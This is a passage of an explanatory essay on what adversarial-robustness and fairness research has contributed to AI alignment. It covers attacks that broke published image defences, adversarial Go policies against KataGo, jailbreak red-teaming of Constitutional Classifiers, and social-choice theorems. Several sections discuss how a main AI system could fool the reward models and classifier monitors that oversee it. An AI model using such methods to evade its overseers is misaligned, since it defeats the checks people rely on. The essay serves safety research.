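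Although a neural network is not a weighted sum, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks behave in a largely linear way, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recounts. Earlier researchers had thought of adversarial examples as isolated blind spots. Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss L. Whichever view is right, an attacker can use the gradient of L to find changes to the image that raise the loss.

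The strongest common attack takes many small steps. After each step it moves the image back inside the permitted limit if it has strayed outside:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))).

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y is the correct label, α is the step size and Π is the projection back inside the limit. Researchers call this method projected gradient descent.

### Training against the attacker

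Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as a single formula:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

S is the set of changes the attacker may make. On CIFAR-10, usually no pixel value may change by more than 8/255, about 3% of its range. The inner part finds the permitted change δ that gives the highest loss on each image, and the outer part chooses the weights that minimize the average of these losses. Adversarial training approximates this by using an attack to find δ.

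Nobody can find the worst change exactly, so the method depends on the attack coming close. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images, and it nearly always ended at about the same loss. They took this as evidence that no other attack using gradients would do much better. Their network kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attacks, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. They wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach" and invited others to attack their models.

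The cost in accuracy on ordinary images remains substantial, according to *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Researchers reported better results with many competing defences. Athalye and colleagues tested nine of them from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the gradient. The networks were still easy to fool, but the usual attack could no longer use the gradient to find a change to the image that would fool them.

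One of the seven defenses replaced each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The digits jump from 0 to 1 instead of changing smoothly, which leaves the attacker without a usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues got around this by running the network forward as usual but replacing the jump with a smooth function when they computed the gradient. The encoding had reportedly achieved 50% accuracy under attack on its own and 80% when combined with adversarial training. Under the new attack, these figures fell to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding achieved about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the combined version had been trained against a weak attack.

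Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues carried one out by averaging the gradient over many random choices of size and padding, which reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

People quote the results of this study in different ways. "Seven of nine" is the fair summary for defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full access and offered no proof. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, with an attack that succeeded 45% of the time. The other two both used adversarial training and did about as well as their inventors had claimed. The study left out three more papers, two that offered mathematical proofs and one that only claimed to resist attackers who cannot see inside the model, which brings the total to 12. The slides for Carlini's talk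 *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* list 13, apparently two correct, seven broken and four out of scope. If so, the slides and the study agree about every defence that was tested, and the slides only add one more paper to those left out.

Two years later, Carlini and three colleagues, including Mądry, chose 13 newer defences and broke all of them. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), Carlini says he had expected to find clear progress. He did find that people were trying harder, since ten of the 13 papers included an attack designed for their own defence. But these attacks were too weak, and the defences failed for the same reason as before. Several teams had argued at length, incorrectly, that their defences did more than spoil the gradient.

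Carlini demonstrated a later case in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk to alignment researchers. The defence came from IEEE S&P, a top computer security conference, and its classifier had 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. When he ran the inventors' own attack on some of the images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack that raises accuracy must be going the wrong way, so he changed one character to reverse its direction, and accuracy fell to 5%.

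He does not name that defence in the talk, but he has written about another flawed defence at the same conference. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, he describes a paper that claimed over 60% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change every pixel by half its full range. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same solid grey square, so no classifier choosing among ten digits can be right more than 10% of the time. Reviewers still accepted the paper. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) identifies the defence as Sabre and reports that correcting one line of the evaluation code reduced its accuracy to 0%. Its inventors changed the defence twice in reply, and Carlini broke both new versions by altering one line.

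### Nine thousand papers and the leaderboard

Carlini told the alignment researchers that people in his field had written over nine thousand papers in ten years and made very limited progress on one small problem. He thought alignment was harder, because bad behaviour is harder to define with a formula than a wrong label is. He said he could test a new image defence in two days. He advised them to choose alignment problems that can be solved without also solving adversarial examples.

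RobustBench, a public leaderboard started in 2020, lets readers check his verdict on progress. It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and corrects a model's score if someone finds a stronger attack. The table shows the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The 2023 figure comes from a paper discussed below.

| Year | Best accuracy under attack | Gain in percentage points |
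|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.0% | – |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 15.5 |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 6.3 |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 5.2 |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 2.6 |
| 2026 (April) | 73.7% | 0 |

"Very limited progress" is too harsh for the first two years, when the record rose by 22 points. It fits the later period well, since the record rose by less than eight points between late 2020 and 2024, and the 2024 model was still in first place in April 2026. Carlini said the trend up to 2020 had made him optimistic, because if it had continued, the record would have reached about 90% by the time he spoke.

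Even the early gains depended heavily on extra training data. In late 2020, the best model trained without extra images scored 57.1%, almost nine percentage points below the top model. Sixteen of the 45 defences on the list did worse than Mądry and colleagues' model, although most of them were newer, and three scored below 0.3%.

The current RobustBench list also shows why a fixed set of attacks is not enough. A method called MeanSparse, added to the record model in June 2024, seemed to raise its accuracy from 73.7% to 75.3%. A stronger attack then cut the figure to 73.1%, slightly less than the model had scored without MeanSparse.

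All these scores would count as failures in other branches of security. Carlini notes in his slides on the ICLR defences that cryptographers design a cipher so that an attack has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of succeeding, and call the cipher broken if that chance doubles. People in machine learning had come to treat a defence as good if attacks failed about half the time.

### Whether more computing power would help

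Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, produced the 73.7% model while asking why the problem remained unsolved. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 images, over 200 combinations in all, and fitted curves to the results. With images as good as real ones, the loss under attack followed

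L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants they estimated. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms, but E remains however much anyone spends.

The curve levels off near 90% when converted into accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time. That is several hundred million times more than their record model used, which was a little over 10²¹. The estimate extrapolates the curve a long way, and a better training method would change it. Still, it suggests that scaling up the present method is unlikely to solve the problem.

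To explain the missing 10%, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered test images that had fooled the record model. They judged 727 of them invalid because the images no longer clearly showed what their labels said. Some had become a blur, and in others the attack had made the subject look like something else, so that people saw a picture labelled "horse" as another animal. If people classified all the remaining test images correctly, average human accuracy on the whole set would be about 90%, close to the limit the curve predicts.

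Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, and the images were designed to fool one particular network. Still, the result shows that part of the model's shortfall comes from a fault in the test. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5% and the human estimate rises to 96.5%. People can recognise most of the remaining images, but the model still fails on about a fifth of them.

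### A guarantee that holds

New attacks cannot break a proven guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improved a method that turns any classifier into one with guaranteed robustness. The new classifier makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, and gives the answer that the original classifier returns most often.

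Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ the probability of the next. If the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the new classifier's answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the classifier answers "cat" for 90% of the noisy copies and "dog" for 10%, R is 0.64. At 99% and 1%, it is 1.16.

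The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. With only two possible answers, this classifier divides all possible images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. A change of length d then lowers the probability of "cat" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p₁). Any real classifier does at least as well. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works, so people can use it with networks of any size, while other methods of proof did not work on networks large enough for ImageNet.

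The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number. A change of length 1 could turn one number from 0 to 1, or alter 1,000 numbers by 8/255 each. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. An image counts as certified if the answer is right and no change within the radius can alter that answer.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
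|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These radii are small. Altering every number in a 224 by 224 photograph by 8/255 is a change of length 12, far larger than any radius in the table. The new classifier also has to run the old one many times for each image, and because it estimates the probabilities from a sample, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. Even so, whether the guarantee holds doesn't depend on what attacks people invent later. In his 2022 slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini called certified robustness on ImageNet the result that surprised him most.

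### Learning to test a defence

The other clear success those slides list is that researchers now know how to evaluate a defence properly if they try hard. The central idea is adaptive evaluation. Athalye and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using everything the attacker knows about it and limited only by the defender's stated rules. They point out that many of their recommendations had already appeared in earlier work, including a 2017 study in which Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

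It is not enough to hold back a few existing attacks for a final test, as one holds back test data, because a real attacker would invent a new one. Athalye and colleagues also list signs that an attack is not working properly:

- An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
- An attacker who cannot see inside the model does better than one who can.
- Random guessing finds mistakes that the gradient missed.
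- A larger permitted change does not lead to more mistakes.
- Some images survive even when the attacker may change them without limit.

The last sign would have exposed Sabre. None of these checks depends on small images or a limit of 8/255, so they can carry over to other systems more easily than the defences can. But the failures of 2020 and 2024 show that publishing good rules did not make researchers or reviewers follow them.

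### What this adds to the effort stock

Carlini suggests that the field may have chosen too hard a problem, since the attacker can see the whole model and change any pixel. Even if so, the research should not be excluded from the body of alignment work on that basis, because unsuccessful efforts count too.

The choice of problem matters more, because a limit on how far each pixel may change was only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person". Bartoldson and colleagues found that it fails as one on some images, and Hendrycks and Mazeika pointed out that it is even less meaningful for an AI system gaming its reward. Work that gained a few more points under this limit should therefore have a low transfer weight. The general formula for adversarial training, the attacks and the rules for testing should have a higher one, because people can apply them with a different limit or none.

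The number of papers is also an unusually bad measure of effort here. Carlini estimated in 2020 that each of the three main machine learning conferences received 50 to 100 new defences a year, too many for the few reviewers who could judge them. A researcher who breaks their own defence after six months of work has little to publish, but could have published it after a weaker test. The literature therefore favours defences that their inventors tested badly. Many of these defences failed because of a mistake that others had already explained, so the papers did not even rule out a new idea.

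At half a researcher-year each, 9,000 papers represent 4,500 researcher-years, more than the roughly 3,000 estimated from headcount for all of technical AI safety. But if the field hadn't existed, alignment researchers would have had to do only some of that work themselves. They would have needed adversarial training, a proof like Cohen and colleagues', and enough broken defences to learn how to test one, but they would not have needed to break the same kind of defence 30 times. If a tenth of the papers would have been worth redoing, the field adds 450 researcher-years to the stock, or about 15% of the headcount estimate.

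## What robustness research gave to the safety of language models

The classifiers in the previous section only had to label pictures. Many plans for aligning AI give a model the more important job of judging another model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, divides the models in these plans into a main system, which acts in the world, and helpers, which train the main system or check it. Helpers include reward models and tools that look inside the main system for hidden goals, and the plan fails if the main system can fool its helpers.

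Hendrycks had made this argument about reward models. The FAR.AI essay extends it to other plans and gives subjective ratings of the ability and incentive the main system would have to fool its helper.

| Plan | Ability | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a reward model's ratings | Medium | High | High |
| Using AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone | Medium | High | High |
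| Imitating human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitating people, then answering harder questions by consulting copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing a system with tests or tools that look inside it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

The incentive is high when the helper's verdict is the training signal, because training then favours whatever earns a good verdict. For example, reward models for language sometimes give high scores to gibberish, so developers penalise a system for drifting too far from its original behaviour. An audit after training creates no such pressure by itself, but a developer who has spent heavily on a model is unlikely to discard it after one failed audit. They will probably adjust the training and try again, and each attempt raises the chance of producing a model that passes without being any safer.

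The essay's guesses, made in March 2023, were a 20% chance of solving adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance of solving it only afterwards, and a 35% chance of never solving it. "Solved" here means only that nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

### Superhuman Go programs

AI assistants might become hard to fool simply by becoming more capable. Go is a favourable test of this hope because the best programs are far stronger than any person, they train by playing against an opponent, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

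Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary could query KataGo's network but not see its weights, and training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet it plays so oddly that amateurs can beat it. It wins because KataGo misjudges certain ring-shaped groups of stones. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of a game it loses. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped somewhat, but with ten million search steps per move it still lost 72% of games.

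FAR.AI researchers worked on this study, so it is not independent support for their essay. But KataGo's developer and others reproduced the weakness, and researchers at DeepMind found that a copy of another superhuman program, AlphaZero, was also exploitable.

KataGo's developer responded with a mild form of adversarial training, starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. The adversary soon won very few games. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 search steps per move.

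Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two new ones. For the first new defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary against the program and training the program against the adversary. For the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, in case the old type was causing the weakness. The table shows the share of games that adversaries won.

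| Defence | Adversaries from before the defence | Adversaries trained against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from known weak positions | 0% | 91% at 512 search steps; 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Low single digits | 81% at 512 search steps; 42% at 65,536 |
| Different type of network | 2.5% | 78% at 65,536 search steps |

(The two figures for new adversaries in the first row come from different versions of KataGo, and those in the second row from different adversaries.)

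All three defences would have looked successful against the old adversary, so the lesson about adaptive evaluation from image research applies here too. The nine rounds did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 search steps won only 4% at 4,096. But another adversary, trained with about a quarter of the defended program's computing power, won 42% at a much higher number of search steps.

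These results are evidence against the hope that capability alone makes a system robust. They are weaker evidence about helpers, because KataGo plays Go rather than judging another system's work, and because each adversary trained against a fixed program. A developer who notices a system gaming its reward model, by contrast, can correct that model during training.

### Adversarial training on text

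Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied adversarial training to language models with alignment in mind. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) sought a method that might one day stop a powerful model from making even one catastrophic mistake. They used injuries in fiction as a harmless substitute for catastrophes. A language model continued a story, and a classifier rejected continuations in which a character got hurt.

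Contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed, and the team added these and automatic paraphrases of them to the training data. In the last round, contractors had a tool for finding failures that included a saliency map of the text, so explainable AI also contributed. The contractors could write whatever they liked, which makes this work closer to Hendrycks and Mazeika's concerns about unlimited attacks than research that limits changes to pixels.

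Adversarial training roughly doubled the average time contractors needed to find a failure, from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool and from 20 to 44 without it. A contractor could still usually find one within an hour. The classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in ordinary stories both before and after the training, so the training had no measurable effect on its reliability there.

The classifier also rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations because the team had set it to be very cautious. The rate was about the same before adversarial training. These rejections did little harm, since the story model could write another continuation, and readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. Refusing a quarter of harmless questions would be a much bigger problem in a chatbot.

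Finding failures one at a time is slow. This was also true in Go, where Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much computing power to find new attacks as to train the defence. Latent adversarial training is meant to avoid this slow search. It uses Mądry and colleagues' formula but adds the attacker's change to the model's internal values instead of its input, so the model is trained to behave well even under the worst permitted change to those values. Researchers can find such a change quickly with gradients because internal values, unlike words, vary smoothly. However, some of these changes may not correspond to any text a person could write, in which case the model learns to resist something that never happens.

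Researchers had published a layer-by-layer version of adversarial training by 2018. In 2019 Christiano and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, discussed a related way to relax adversarial training, and in 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues proposed latent adversarial training as a defence against unforeseen failures. However, *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists latent adversarial training among several kinds of defence that offer no formal guarantee, and reports that the first evaluations of some of them were too optimistic.

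### Classifiers around a chatbot

Researchers also adapted the search for attacks from images to text, and companies now have to protect chatbots against jailbreaks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence developed at Anthropic that leaves the chatbot unchanged and adds two classifiers. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the chatbot writes it and can stop the reply at any point.

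To train the classifiers, the team wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, which they call a constitution, and had a language model generate examples of each. From the examples of permitted content, such as school chemistry, the classifiers learn not to block harmless questions. The team also had a model invent new jailbreak attempts and trained the classifiers on them, which is a form of adversarial training.

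Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but none found a way to make it answer all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. However, this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

A later version blocked over 95% of a set of new jailbreak attempts, while the chatbot alone refused 14%. This version raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. These results came from automated tests, whereas the long human test was done on the earlier version.

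*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared the older classifier design with three new ones, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A serious failure meant that a single attack method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

| Design | Serious failures found | Per million attempts | Computing cost, compared with the older design | Ordinary requests refused |
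|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and reply | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, probe and classifier together for suspicious cases | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The biggest improvement is in cost. The probe in the last design computes

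σ(w · h + b),

where h holds values from inside the chatbot, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability. Since the chatbot has already computed h, the probe needs very little extra work. In an example with publicly available models, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token and a small separate classifier about 8 billion. The probe passed only about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The two also tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores gave better protection than either did alone. This defence therefore depends on a technique from the older interpretability literature as well as on robustness research.

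The improvement in protection is less certain. The last design faced about 198,000 attempts. If it were no better than the design above it in the table, testers would have found 1.7 serious failures on average, and one or none about half the time. Even at the older design's failure rate, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also protected different chatbots, and the team changed the questions and rewards partway through.

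Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points reported for the older design in 2025. The difference is much smaller in their own test, where the older design's rate was 0.073%. Two of the newer designs refused fewer ordinary requests than the final one.

Anthropic organised these tests of its own product. For the design with two classifiers in sequence, no tester in the rewards programme found a method that got detailed enough answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme did, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort. The failure rates therefore depend heavily on who does the testing.

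### Harder problems and old mistakes

Carlini, who had warned alignment researchers about the slow progress on images, co-wrote Rando and colleagues' paper, which argues that robustness is harder to achieve in language models. With images, everyone agrees on what counts as a wrong label and on how far an attacker may change each pixel. With chatbots, people disagree about which replies are harmful, and an attacker can send any text. If a company publishes a model's weights, the attacker can also retrain the model.

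That makes the problem harder to solve as well as to define. Guarantees like Cohen and colleagues' need a limit on what the attacker can do, and nobody has a sensible one for prompts. Adversarial training needs strong attacks to train on, but Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated methods were still worse than people at finding them.

Evaluation is also harder. Researchers often use a language model to judge whether a reply is harmful, and an attack that fools the chatbot may fool the judge too. The weakness that FAR.AI worried about in alignment plans therefore also affects the experiments. In an extreme case, a defence could block every reply that the judge would call harmful and get a perfect score, however bad the judge was. Researchers also have to check that the chatbot is still useful, since it could be perfectly safe by refusing everything. Companies often change their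 models without saying so, which makes results difficult to reproduce.

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) fear that the field will again produce weak defences and correct them late. In image research, outsiders broke more than 50 published defences. Schwinn and colleagues expect fewer such corrections for language models, because the experiments cost more and the attacks work less well, so a bad defence could keep its good reputation for longer.

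Athalye and colleagues treat a defence that survives unlimited changes to the input as a sign of a faulty test. This sign is also less useful for language models, because automated attacks on them often fail even when the changes are unlimited. A failed attack may therefore mean either that the defence is good or that the attack is poor.

Schwinn and colleagues also object to benchmarks that mix robustness with disagreements about what a model should do. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure, even though certain models do it without being attacked. They suggest simpler tests, such as training a model to reveal a secret key only in response to one particular input. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could measure how close their methods come to finding it, without having to judge whether an output is harmful. However, researchers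 may work for years on a convenient test that has little to do with real attacks, as happened with the limit on pixel changes.

### Reasons for optimism

An attacker has fewer options with a short text than with an image. If each value in a CIFAR-10 photograph may change by up to 8/255, there are about 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible versions of the photograph. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are only about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens. But nobody can check 10⁴⁷ prompts, and once prompts reach about 800 tokens, there are as many possible prompts as versions of the photograph.

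More importantly, words can't be varied continuously, so gradients are less useful for finding attacks. This hinders people who test defences as much as people who attack them. Schwinn and colleagues think it makes current models look more robust than they are.

A better reason for optimism is that a chatbot's replies have meaning that another model can check. An image classifier returns only a label, and a second program can check it only by solving the same problem again. Schwinn and colleagues, though pessimistic overall, acknowledge this advantage and cite the success of input and output classifiers.

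Some researchers also think that jailbreaks are a simpler problem than adversarial images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for a picture of guacamole but not for a picture of a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, so it is hard to define what the chatbot must never say.

Companies can also watch how people use a chatbot and update its defences. The Go results suggest this could help a lot, since defending against a known attack was easy and the successful adversaries had trained against a program that didn't change. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that adapt while the attacker is still learning. According to the FAR.AI essay, this is an easier problem than building a system with no weaknesses, but attackers could influence what the system learns.

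Updates help only if someone notices the failure and can still limit the damage. A company can't recall weapon instructions that a user has already copied, or update a model whose weights are on other people's computers. Keeping defences secret may slow attackers, but it also stops outside researchers from testing those defences properly.

I think these arguments justify more optimism about chatbots that companies run themselves than the history of image defences suggests. They are much weaker reasons for optimism about models with published weights.

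### Misuse and alignment

Jailbreak research is mainly about misuse, the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions because a user has deceived it about their purpose may still be trying to do what its developer wants. If so, it has made a mistake but isn't misaligned in the sense used here. A chatbot that knowingly helps a malicious user is harder to classify, because it works for both the user, who wants the help, and the developer, who has forbidden it.

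*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar distinction between outside and inside threats. A developer can protect a system from outsiders by restricting who may use it, but can't isolate a helper from the main system in the same way, because the helper has to examine the main system's behaviour to train or check it. The developer can at most limit what the main system learns about the helper.

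Ziegler et al.'s project is directly relevant to alignment because they were testing a way to prevent rare but catastrophic failures, although their attackers were people. The Go studies are relevant by analogy, since their adversaries were rewarded in training for exploiting a fixed network and so resemble a system trained against a reward model. Rando et al. and Schwinn et al. write mostly about misuse, but their doubts about using language models as judges also apply to alignment.

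Constitutional Classifiers protect against misuse. Sharma and colleagues say that developers could rewrite the rules to cover misaligned behaviour, and a probe that takes little compute and monitors every reply would be useful for that. But their tests are weak evidence of how well this would work, because the attackers were people outside the system and the chatbot was not trying to get past the classifiers. If a developer rewarded the chatbot for replies that the classifiers accept, it might learn to fool them, and the arrangement would then carry the high risk that FAR.AI assigns to reward models. Listing every way a model might work against its developer is also harder than listing forbidden chemistry.

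A count of alignment research should therefore not include all jailbreak work in full. The 2026 conference count classes red-teaming as safety, but many of those papers probably concern only misuse. The research on images also contributes little to the approach FAR.AI favoured in 2023, which was to design alignment methods that still work when a helper can be fooled. The essay called that problem highly neglected, although thousands of papers on pixel changes had already been published.

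## What fairness research gave to alignment

Fairness researchers often study cases where people agree about what happened but disagree about what the system should have done. Alignment researchers face the same difficulty whenever a system works for more than one person. People who attack image classifiers usually avoid it, because they can take it for granted that a picture of a cat should be labeled "cat".

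### Two standards that conflict

The argument over the court score that ProPublica examined was of this kind. ProPublica found that error rates differed between two groups of defendants who did not reoffend, while the firm found that a high-risk rating meant about the same risk in both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both findings can be true, and that the second makes some imbalance in the errors unavoidable.

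Her formula links four quantities, each measured within one group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of people who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders with a low-risk rating.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating.

The score catches a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders. For each one it catches, it also flags (1 − PPV)/PPV people who will not reoffend. Dividing the number of false alarms by the number of non-reoffenders gives

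FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR).

Suppose PPV is 0.6 and FNR is 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 50% and 30%.

| | Base rate of 50% | Base rate of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone with a high-risk rating | 583 | 350 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating | 233 | 140 |
| All non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
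| False positive rate | 47% | 20% |

People rated high-risk reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the score misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who will not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group as in the second. If that rating adds a year in detention, non-reoffenders serve an average of 5.6 extra months in the first group and 2.4 in the second.

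In the court data, the base rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Under the formula, if PPV and FNR had been equal for both groups, the false positive rate would have been 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The real gap was wider because the FNR was lower for Black defendants.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that are probabilities. Its first fairness condition is that scores are calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The other two are that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too.

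Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1−p)x. Rearranging gives

x = p/(1−p) × (1−y).

If p differs between the groups but x and y do not, this can hold only when y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the score predicts everyone perfectly. Otherwise, the base rates must be equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can approximately meet all three conditions only when one of these two cases approximately holds. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to judges as well as software.

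Both results take the recorded outcomes as given. Here "reoffended" mostly means that the police arrested someone again. If they arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, the base rates will differ for that reason too.

### Aligning a system with people who disagree

The theorems show that it may be impossible for any AI system to meet every requirement on a list, even if each one is reasonable. More training will remove the conflict only to the extent that it brings the model close to perfect prediction, so someone has to decide which requirement matters most.

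But this conflict is between standards, and even one person who wanted both would face it. When people want different things, a developer also needs a way to combine their preferences. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers who train a reward model on many people's judgments usually assume those judgments all reflect one true reward function. If the people disagree, training still combines their preferences, by a rule that nobody chose openly.

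The rule can decide the outcome. In an example from the same paper, 23 people rank three options, which could be three replies from a chatbot.

| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

One rule gives two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Another rule removes the option with the fewest first places, C, and A then beats B 12 to 11. A third rule compares the options in pairs. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the rule discards the narrowest majority, A over B, and B wins.

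Kenneth Arrow had proved in 1951 that no rule avoids every problem of this kind. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking. If such a rule respects any preference that everyone shares, and its choice between A and B depends only on how people rank A against B, then it lets one person decide everything. Designers of voting systems usually give up the last condition.

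Alignment researchers drew directly on this older theory, known as social choice. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) discusses its impossibility theorems, and *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), according to Conitzer and colleagues, applies Arrow's theorem to training on human feedback. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) studies the more realistic case in which a developer hears from only some of the people, about only some of the issues. The fairness theorems offer a similar lesson, but they probably saved alignment researchers little work, because Arrow's theorem was already 65 years old when Kleinberg and colleagues published theirs, and it deals more directly with people who disagree.

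### Removing gender from word embeddings

Fairness researchers contributed more through their methods. The arithmetic on word embeddings that turns "king" into "queen" can also produce stereotypes. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) reported several from an embedding trained on Google News, including the one in its title.

They took ten pairs of words such as "she" and "he", computed the difference within each pair, and found that one direction accounted for most of the variation in these differences. Call it g, with length 1. For each word that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", they removed the part of its embedding w that lay along g:

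w′ = w − (w · g) g.

They then rescaled w′ to length 1. At least five of ten raters saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the 150 analogies that the embedding produced from "she" and "he" before the change, and in 6% afterwards. The embedding completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "nurse" before the change and "physician" afterwards. It did about as well as before on standard tests of word meaning.

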